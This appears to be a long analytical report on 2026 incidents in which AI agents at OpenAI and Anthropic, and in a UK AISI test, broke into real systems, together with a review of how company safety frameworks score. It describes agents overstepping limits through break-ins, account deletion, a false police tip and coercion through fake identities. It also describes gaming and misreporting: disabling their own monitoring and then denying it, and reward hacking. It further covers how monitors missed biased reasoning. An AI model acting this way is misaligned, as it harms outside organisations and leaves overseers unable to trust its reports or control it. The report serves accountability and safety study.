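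Hugging Face published its post-mortem four weeks before OpenAI did. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found Hugging Face's report more technical than OpenAI's, with code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI's report had no code snippets, left out the striking agent messages that its staff had shown at Black Hat, and didn't include the agents' initial prompt.

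The other documents partly fill these gaps. OpenAI quoted more of the agents' messages in the summary it published the same day, and Wijk and colleagues reported that the instructions had clearly told agents to use only the intended method. Other developers could still use the exact wording to check whether their own tests encourage the same behaviour. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

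### The cases that came out later

On 28 July, OpenAI had said that its models also accessed four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It said it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. The statement may have been accurate, but it gave the public little idea of how many other websites the agents had reached.

In early September, outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a German programming wiki since mid-May. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about the edits for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the case because it was similar to ones it had already shared. The company also said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

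After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported signs of agent activity on more websites, including a Vanderbilt University page where agents had left a user's access key in a public log.

OpenAI had written in August that misbehaviour by agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. That difficulty in classifying incidents may have kept the May sighting from the people who handle security, and it seems to have affected disclosure too. OpenAI treated the wiki case as another example of a known research problem, but the people who ran the wiki had thousands of edits to deal with. A simpler rule would be to notify the owner whenever an agent enters or changes someone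 else's system without permission, however OpenAI classifies the event.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so they provide little evidence of whether the August safeguards work, but they show that the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern. Publishing them was better than waiting for outsiders to find each one.

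One of the June cases involved a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI either took months to find the breach or found it sooner and was slow to tell the government. Better monitoring would help with the first problem, but the second needs a deadline for notification. In its August plan, OpenAI promised to clarify who coordinates notices to affected parties, without saying how soon they should go out.

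The newest cases are more informative about the new procedures. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent incidents in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

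OpenAI disclosed these cases soon after they happened, which it hadn't done with the wiki. But it had warned in August that models might attack the controls around them, and two months later its agents could still interfere with some of those controls. The 30-minute limit doesn't help if an agent can stop the alert that starts it. OpenAI needs at least one monitor that the agents being monitored don't have permission to change. It could also publish how many serious alerts it has had since August and how long staff took to stop each run, so outsiders could see whether the new rule is working.

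## Anthropic's search for similar failures

OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar incidents. By 24 July it had found three in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed any of them before the search.

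The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find hidden information, the "flag", by breaking into another machine on a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review. On 27 July it told Irregular, the security company that had built the test environments, and tried to contact the three organisations. The two it reached hadn't noticed the break-ins either. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

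### What the search found, and what it missed

Anthropic used AI agents to search 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents occurred in six of those runs, or about one run in 23,500.

The search missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, and they showed a fourth break-in, from January.

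| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organisation's machine, took credentials and read one person's personal information | It used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that it mistook for the fictional target. In at least one, it deleted a user's account | It lost access to the company's system |
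| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It recognised that the target was real and stopped |

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring, but finding four known cases is only limited evidence that the search would catch others.

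Outsiders have confirmed one detail, the name of Mythos 5's package. *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter (Hakan, 2026), describes how a member of an online group that tracks AI agents worked out that it was called "mlflow-ui".

### Why nobody had noticed

Anthropic had started a company-wide effort to improve its security in early April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. The company watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

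Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, it would have had about a 6% chance of picking at least one of the six (1 − 0.99⁶). With a 10% sample, the chance would still have been under 50%. Anthropic hasn't said how large its samples were.

The break-ins were possible because a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company checked the connection before the tests. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It had turned off its cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do, so little else could prevent the break-ins once that layer failed.

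The prompts made things worse because they falsely described Claude as having no internet access and didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. When Claude found a real company's website, it therefore had some reason to think the site was part of the exercise. In the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional target also shared a name with a real website.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that this was an evaluation supply-chain problem, because one partner had built all four environments. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* adds that OpenAI reported a similar incident in a misconfigured Irregular environment. Irregular says it has fixed the problems. Developers benefit from using the same specialist tester, but its mistakes can then affect several of them.

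### The UK institute's own incident

A better-configured environment wouldn't have been enough on its own, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same week. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers.

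In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so there were fewer than 19 separate failures.

That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

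AISI noticed the activity within days, whereas Anthropic had taken months. It began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July AISI's security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general security monitoring. AISI had no monitor for the test itself, and an agent that hadn't used Tor might have gone on for longer.

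AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also found that a faulty prompt had led some agents to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its intended scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because other agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

### A second look at the models' behaviour

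In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It reasoned that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written about its beliefs.

The evidence against the first explanation is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the result of each action on its own, without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence after about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

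Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went beyond the test environment in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as without the added signs. It reliably abandoned its original route to publication only after being told explicitly that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet.

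Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission. When Anthropic added a notice that access wasn't permitted, the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact involved reading data rather than altering it.

In July, Anthropic listed the research model's decision to stop among its reasons for "cautious optimism". When the company replayed that moment, the same model stopped only about 5% of the time. Anthropic now says the original decision may have been a "lucky outcome".

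Anthropic was right to publish quickly, since the affected organisations and other developers needed to know. But a company can report within a week what happened and wait to state the cause until it has done this kind of testing.

Its tests before release hadn't revealed behaviour this severe either. None had combined a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed evidence about whether the environment was real. Anthropic has since added a test that does, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models are clearly better, but the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour and the environment really is simulated, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic's guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) warns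 that a safety claim can't be more reliable than the evaluation supporting it.

### New rules for testing partners

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic also paused some training. Before restarting the outside tests, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic says it also follows.

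| Practice | What testers should do | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. Allow a connection only to the model, and keep the access keys outside | Irregular's environments had an open route to the internet |
| Checks before a run | Verify the configuration, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the challenge has a solution | Nobody had checked the connection. The Opus 4.6 model's target had become unreachable |
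| Explicit scope | State the permitted targets and actions, and phrase limits as instructions | The prompts wrongly said there was no internet access and set no limits |
| Live monitoring | Watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of scope | Anthropic found the break-ins months later |

The rule about phrasing is a small but sensible change. A model told "You do not have internet access" can discover that it does, and might then conclude that the internet it has found is part of the simulation. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has misconfigured the network.

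Checking that the challenge has a solution would help with a problem that OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic all ran into. Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to stop seven more times, but it also kept looking for other ways in and eventually broke into someone else's machine. A check before the run wouldn't have caught a target that broke partway through, so testers also need to make sure a model can quit.

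Anthropic's experiments suggest that telling a model which targets are permitted may not restrain it for long. When the company inserted a reminder of the permitted targets just before a harmful action, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The real runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction at the start might have little effect by the end. The experiments replayed runs from points where the model was already misbehaving, and a clear limit from the outset might have kept it from starting. Still, testers would be wise to repeat the limits during a long run and to enforce them with network controls as well.

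Live monitoring has a similar weakness. Anthropic ran an existing monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. But in the research model's incident, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it. Testers should therefore probably run one monitor that is given the reasoning and another that isn't.

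Anthropic has also built a live monitor that blocks attempts to probe or escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company says the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in the three incidents it has studied in depth. Like OpenAI's replay of its own breach, this is an easier test than detecting a new kind of attack.

AISI chose similar remedies. It now has to justify giving a model internet access instead of allowing it by default, and is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. Neither AISI nor Anthropic has ruled out internet access, because some tests are unrealistic without it.

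The August announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic will verify that partners follow the practices. In July, Anthropic had promised "more rigorous assurance work" with vendors. That work matters because the original failure was a misunderstanding between two companies that each thought the environment was sealed.

### Cleaning up the training environments

Containment limits the damage a model can do, but it doesn't explain why the model acted as it did. Anthropic's explanation partly involves its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises during training. If a task is flawed, the model may learn to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, which is called "reward hacking". OpenAI had identified the same problem in its post-mortem.

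Anthropic had been dealing with this problem for months before the July review. In February, it noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training environments.

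By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated tools flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and flaws accumulated faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning. Such training could teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which would make monitors that read its written reasoning less useful.

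In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software behind them, set a common specification, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. It flagged more than 10% of the environments during the freeze, but that figure includes broken and misconfigured tasks as well as those that rewarded cheating.

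The new process still missed some flawed environments. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer. Better detectors would do less to prevent these dismissals, because the detectors had already caught the flaws. Anthropic is making warnings harder to dismiss. It hasn't said how many correct warnings its reviewers dismissed, or whether anyone now checks a sample of dismissals.

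Anthropic also now regrets its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two versions, and included a few tasks designed to teach a model to accept failure and respect boundaries in the training of only one. Staff suspected that these tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version trained without them, which employees found much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

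Later experiments indicated that the boundary tasks weren't particularly responsible for the laziness, and that removing them probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. The decision to remove them resembles OpenAI's with GPT-4o, where people liked using the new version and the warning signs were faint. Anthropic says it won't accept this kind of compromise with more powerful models.

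### A model trained to cheat

To find out how flawed training environments could affect a model, Anthropic trained one similar in size to Claude Opus on 80 of them. These were real training environments that models had already exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable.

Anthropic then put the model through simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, with another AI model generating the results of its actions. The tested model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. It appeared well behaved in tests with no obvious grader to please, so ordinary alignment tests could easily miss the problem.

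Comparisons with other models strengthen the result. Anthropic ran the hacking simulations on the model as it was before the extra training and on several public Claude models, and none misbehaved as much as the model trained to cheat. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, that model attacked in 38% of runs (uncertainty range roughly 26% to 52%), while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

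This is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can make it willing to attack outsiders, but weaker evidence about what caused the real incidents. Anthropic chose only environments with known flaws, whereas most environments in a normal training run are presumably sound. The simulated attack was also deliberately easy, and the model could find notes from other agents explaining how to carry it out.

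Mythos 5's results complicate the explanation further. It never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, although it had attacked real systems in July's cases and did badly in the new capture-the-flag test. Anthropic also found that milder forms of biased reasoning didn't become more common during the model's training. The company suspects that reward hacking partly caused the incidents, but it couldn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

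Removing flawed environments is still worthwhile, because a task that rewards cheating teaches a model to cheat, whether or not that leads to a break-in.

### Real websites

All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests where someone had told Claude to hack something. In September, Anthropic thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. On 9 October, it published a set of milder cases from its evaluations and internal use.

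Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the actions into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

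The sensitive form was a police tip. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and claimed to have seen someone who matched a description. It left the name and contact fields blank.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Anthropic then suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The August practices had made isolation the default for hacking tests, but a model being tested on filling in forms can bother a real police department without hacking anything. The suspension closes that gap, but testing on a copy of a website can't reveal everything a model would do on the real one.

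The October cases also show that the September assurance of "no other cases of similar or worse severity" was limited, because Anthropic's wider search could support it while smaller incidents went unmentioned. The company now plans to publish such findings regularly, with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

### Would Anthropic have found them alone?

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led a group of lawmakers who wrote to Anthropic on 10 August with questions about the break-ins. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the company's reply insufficient and wrote that nothing in it suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

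He was probably right about the systems Anthropic had in July. Anthropic started its search because of OpenAI, and it has since acknowledged that it had left a gap in this area. Its later tests suggest that the transcript monitor would have caught the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents if it had been running on the partner's tests, but would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident even then.

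Anthropic still deserves credit for searching when it had no sign of a problem, and for publishing the results within a week. METR (2026) said on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Disclosure should prompt others to search like this, but developers shouldn't need a rival's accident to start looking. Anthropic could repeat its search on a schedule, and plant a few known examples to measure how many the search misses.

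Casar also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth. Its update on 31 August had mentioned only three, although it had come across the missing transcripts that month. It may have needed the time to investigate and notify the victim, but it hasn't published the dates that would show this.

He also asked what Anthropic knew before the review, including whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, who was responsible for checking the logs, and how often Anthropic's models had acted outside their permitted environments over the past year. He objected that, while the company withheld the logs, outsiders couldn't test its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the break-ins. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript on 9 September, which partly answers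 that objection, but it has withheld other transcripts to protect the affected organisations.

METR is in a better position to get answers because it can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. By 9 September, it had signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents independently. The first term was eight weeks, but Anthropic said METR could have as long as it needed. AISI also plans to have METR review its incident.

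METR doesn't appear to have published findings from either inquiry by early December. Its assignment at OpenAI didn't cover how the company had handled early warnings. At Anthropic, interviews with staff and a search of the network logs could establish whether the company had any early warnings.

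## Scoring twelve company frameworks against older risk management

The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic exposed weak procedures only after those procedures had failed. Another way to find weaknesses is to compare a company's framework with how older dangerous industries manage risk. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, did this for twelve companies, and the highest score was 34%.

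### What aviation and nuclear power expect

Aviation starts with a limit on acceptable risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. A failure is catastrophic if it would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that the regulator sets this limit, so a manufacturer can't relax it when a project runs late.

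Engineers then search systematically for ways the system could exceed the limit. Aviation and nuclear power do this with probabilistic risk assessment, which uses event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to the failures that could cause it.

The trees also connect test results to risk. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the backup pump fails 1 time in 100, and operators miss the problem 1 time in 10. If these failures are independent, all three happen together about once in a million years. If a test shows that the pump really fails 1 time in 50, the estimated risk doubles.

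Under international standards such as ISO 31000, top management is accountable for managing risk and a separate body is accountable for overseeing how it does so, according to Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*.

### From a tolerance to a test score

In SaferAI's proposal for AI, set out by Campos and colleagues, a developer first sets a risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept. Ideally, this is expressed as probability multiplied by severity, per year. The developer then chooses measurable signs of how dangerous a model is, called key risk indicators, and of how well the safeguards work, called key control indicators, with a threshold for each. If a model reaches a risk threshold before the safeguards reach the matching control threshold, development stops until they do.

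This example uses invented numbers for Heron, the hypothetical model from the first section. Its developer will accept $100 million a year in expected extra damage from cyberattacks. It expects 50 criminal groups a year to try using Heron against a large company, and each successful attack to cause $100 million in damage. Experts estimate that a model able to solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks would raise each group's chance of success by 10 percentage points.

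Without safeguards, the expected extra damage is 50 × 0.10 × $100 million = $500 million a year. To bring that down to $100 million, the safeguards have to stop 80% of the groups from getting useful help. The risk threshold is therefore 60% on the hacking tasks, and the control threshold is 80%.

If the best available safeguards stop only 60% of the groups, the developer has to limit Heron's abilities instead. To stay within the tolerance, Heron can then raise each group's chance of success by at most 5 percentage points (50 × 0.05 × $100 million × 0.4 = $100 million). Campos and colleagues think developers will often be in this position, because few safeguards exist for the most serious risks.

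The expert estimate is the hardest input to get. Campos and colleagues suggest a structured survey. It might ask what hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. The answers could still be badly wrong. If the estimate assumes 50 groups will try and 100 do, the expected damage doubles. But a critic can dispute the figure of 50 more easily than a promise to act when a model can "significantly help" an attacker.

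### 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues turned this proposal into 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. These are risk identification (the search for dangers), risk analysis and evaluation (tolerances and indicators), risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring), and risk governance (who decides and who checks).

A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention it, 50% if it covered it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we may" scored lower than wording such as "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it. SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores (12 frameworks on 65 criteria), so a company can point to the specific scores it disagrees with.

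Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The Emirati company G42 got 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each got 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

| Dimension | Highest score | Median | Best existing clauses combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
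| Risk treatment | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows the score a company would get if it copied the best clause any of the twelve had written for each criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median.

The 54% estimate is useful, but it probably makes improvement look a little too easy. Companies outside the five leading developers had the top score on 16 of the criteria, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework. G42 had the top scores for a management risk committee and for external audits, so the 54% partly reflects SaferAI's own advice.

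### What the frameworks leave out

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on looking for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Campos and colleagues give the example of a developer that, without such a search, might test what a model learned about biology in training but overlook that the model can now read many papers a user gives it.

No company scored above 22% on risk tolerance. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives figures for casualties and economic damage, and xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept.

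The frameworks also scored poorly on setting measurable targets for safeguards, such as keeping the success rate of jailbreaks below 1%. None scored above 10%. Anthropic had measured how many attacks its biology classifiers blocked, but didn't specify in its framework how many they had to block. Measures against losing control of a model scored lowest of all the safeguards, with a median of 6%.

Independent oversight was also rare. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit. All twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside testers' findings. Anthropic's current policy, which lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential, would presumably score higher on the second measure.

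### Which versions SaferAI scored

These results are for frameworks from 2025. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. The OpenAI framework it scored still appears to be current.

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers scored both again. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling as an example of substantially faster AI research and named three councils involved in governance. Version 3.0 dropped both the figure and the councils' names. Both changes lowered scores, and neither company gave a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic, which explained its reasons for version 3 at length.

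The study doesn't cover version 3 of Anthropic's policy. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but the institute's own index, which its reviewers score, doesn't include SaferAI's figures. Version 3 should gain points for external review and lose some for halting development. Under version 2.2, Anthropic received only 50% for its halting commitments, the same as OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Because there are 65 criteria, dropping the policy's best-known promise might hardly change the total, so the individual scores are worth reading too.

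### What each side could borrow

Ziosi and colleagues compared five company frameworks with international risk standards and found gaps in both. Companies rarely define risk, explain why they chose their thresholds, or say how a test result translates into likelihood and severity. Readers also can't tell whether a level like "High" means the same amount of risk in different areas, such as biology and cybersecurity.

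The standards predate general-purpose AI, and they rarely include outside testing of models or quick early tests that trigger more thorough ones. ISO reviews its standards every five years, far less often than Anthropic revises its policy. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the standards with the companies' approach, which seems sensible. A company could keep its quick tests and frequent revisions and still explain what probability of harm each threshold represents.

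One obstacle is that outsiders often can't interpret the tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts. Its checklist has six parts:

- what threat the test relates to, and what result would show or rule out a dangerous ability
- how many questions there were, and how people or models graded them
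- which version of the model the company tested, with which safeguards on, and how testers drew out its abilities
- how the model scored, over how many runs and with how much uncertainty
- how people did on the same test, or why a human comparison wasn't feasible
- how the results led to the conclusion, how long staff had to interpret them before release, and who disagreed

OpenAI's account of the biology test it gave Astra covers several of these points, including the type of questions, the experts' score and the effect of refusals. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that if a detail would help an attacker, the developer should show it to an independent body, which then writes a statement for the public report.

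STREAM measures how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is, so a company could score well by describing a poor test perfectly. Readers would at least be able to see that the test was poor.

### The AI Safety Index

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, from July 2026, has 37 indicators in six areas. Besides safety frameworks, they cover matters such as companies' tests, their record of harm and their treatment of whistleblowers. For frameworks, the index uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, but the expert reviewers decide how to weigh them. The reviewers considered evidence up to 3 June, including version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy.

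| Company | SaferAI score | Index grade for safety framework | Index grade overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The index also gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D− overall and failed DeepSeek and Mistral. It lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table but a C+ in its text.

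SaferAI gave OpenAI's document 33%, while the reviewers gave the same document a C+. The C+ sounds much better mostly because the scales differ, since SaferAI measured distance from an ideal and the reviewers used school grades. The two mostly agree on the order of the companies, which is more informative than the grades. Both also criticise vague thresholds, weak independent oversight and clauses that let a company relax its standards when competitors do.

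This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the index uses SaferAI's indicators and SaferAI staff helped write the Oxford comparison. All three would probably share any gaps in SaferAI's approach.

SaferAI and the index ranked Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite order. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead because Meta had published concrete threat scenarios and made firmer commitments to monitor models after release, but that lead is too small to mean much. The index put Google DeepMind ahead, though both companies had revised their frameworks by then.

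SaferAI and the index's reviewers differ more usefully on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee with clear duties, but only 50% for its ability to challenge management. The index's reviewers concentrated on the leaders' power to overrule the group. Their emphasis seems right, because a company could raise its SaferAI score by setting up a committee with no power.

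The index looked beyond the frameworks and also found problems in what companies do. No company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model the index examined. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its models "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

### Promises and practice

A high score doesn't show that a company keeps the promises in its framework. xAI got 75% for promising to disclose its risk assessments. It had earlier released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results.

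Anthropic is a more troubling example because it had the highest score for risk treatment. The policy SaferAI scored was in force for most of the eleven months when Anthropic's biology classifiers weren't running on its contractors' platforms, and nobody could have learned about that gap from reading the policy.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may manage risk better or worse than its framework describes. But they say they chose practices a company ought to document publicly, so a low score means the framework as written probably describes inadequate risk management. They add that only independent audits can show whether a company is more or less careful than its framework suggests.

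The contractor gap supports them on that point. Anthropic scored 25% on internal audit, and an auditor who checked whether the promised safeguards ran on every route to Claude might have found the gap much sooner. Readers can learn from a score that nobody has the job of checking safeguards, even though they can't learn from it that a safeguard is off.

If GovAI is right to prefer the candour of Anthropic's version 3, scoring promises could also encourage the wrong ones. A company that promises an unrealistic pause can outscore one that admits it wouldn't pause. The index's reviewers, however, want Anthropic to restore its pause commitment. They are right that a weaker promise gives outsiders less to hold a company to, but a restored promise would be of little use unless Anthropic had a realistic way to keep it.

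### Rules built on accidents

A deeper objection is that AI developers can't check their risk estimates the way older industries can. Aircraft fly so many hours that engineers can compare their estimates with real failures. Nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted biological attacks or of models escaping human control, so a tolerance of "one in a million" might be a guess, even though it looks like a measurement. Anthropic gave up its sixfold testing margin for a similar reason.

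Stelling and colleagues accept that other industries built their safety practices by learning from accidents, but conclude that AI developers need to do more in advance because some AI disasters could be irreversible. Nuclear engineers can't rely on learning from repeated meltdowns either, so they estimate the probability of each step that would lead to one. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, and would accept a described scenario with a probability until better numbers exist.

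This only partly answers the objection. A reactor's pumps and valves have failure records, while many steps in an AI threat model depend on what criminals will try or how a new model will behave. Heron's developer could measure how many hacking tasks the model solves, but it would still be guessing about the 50 groups. A company under pressure to release a model could also choose guesses that let the model pass. Publishing the estimates would make that harder, and giving ranges would be more honest than giving single figures.

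Formal methods don't guarantee honesty in older industries either. McCaslin and colleagues point out that Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. SaferAI also didn't score any airlines or reactor operators, so nobody knows how they would score on the same scale. Many might fall well short of 100%, especially if they give their most detailed safety documents to regulators and not to the public.

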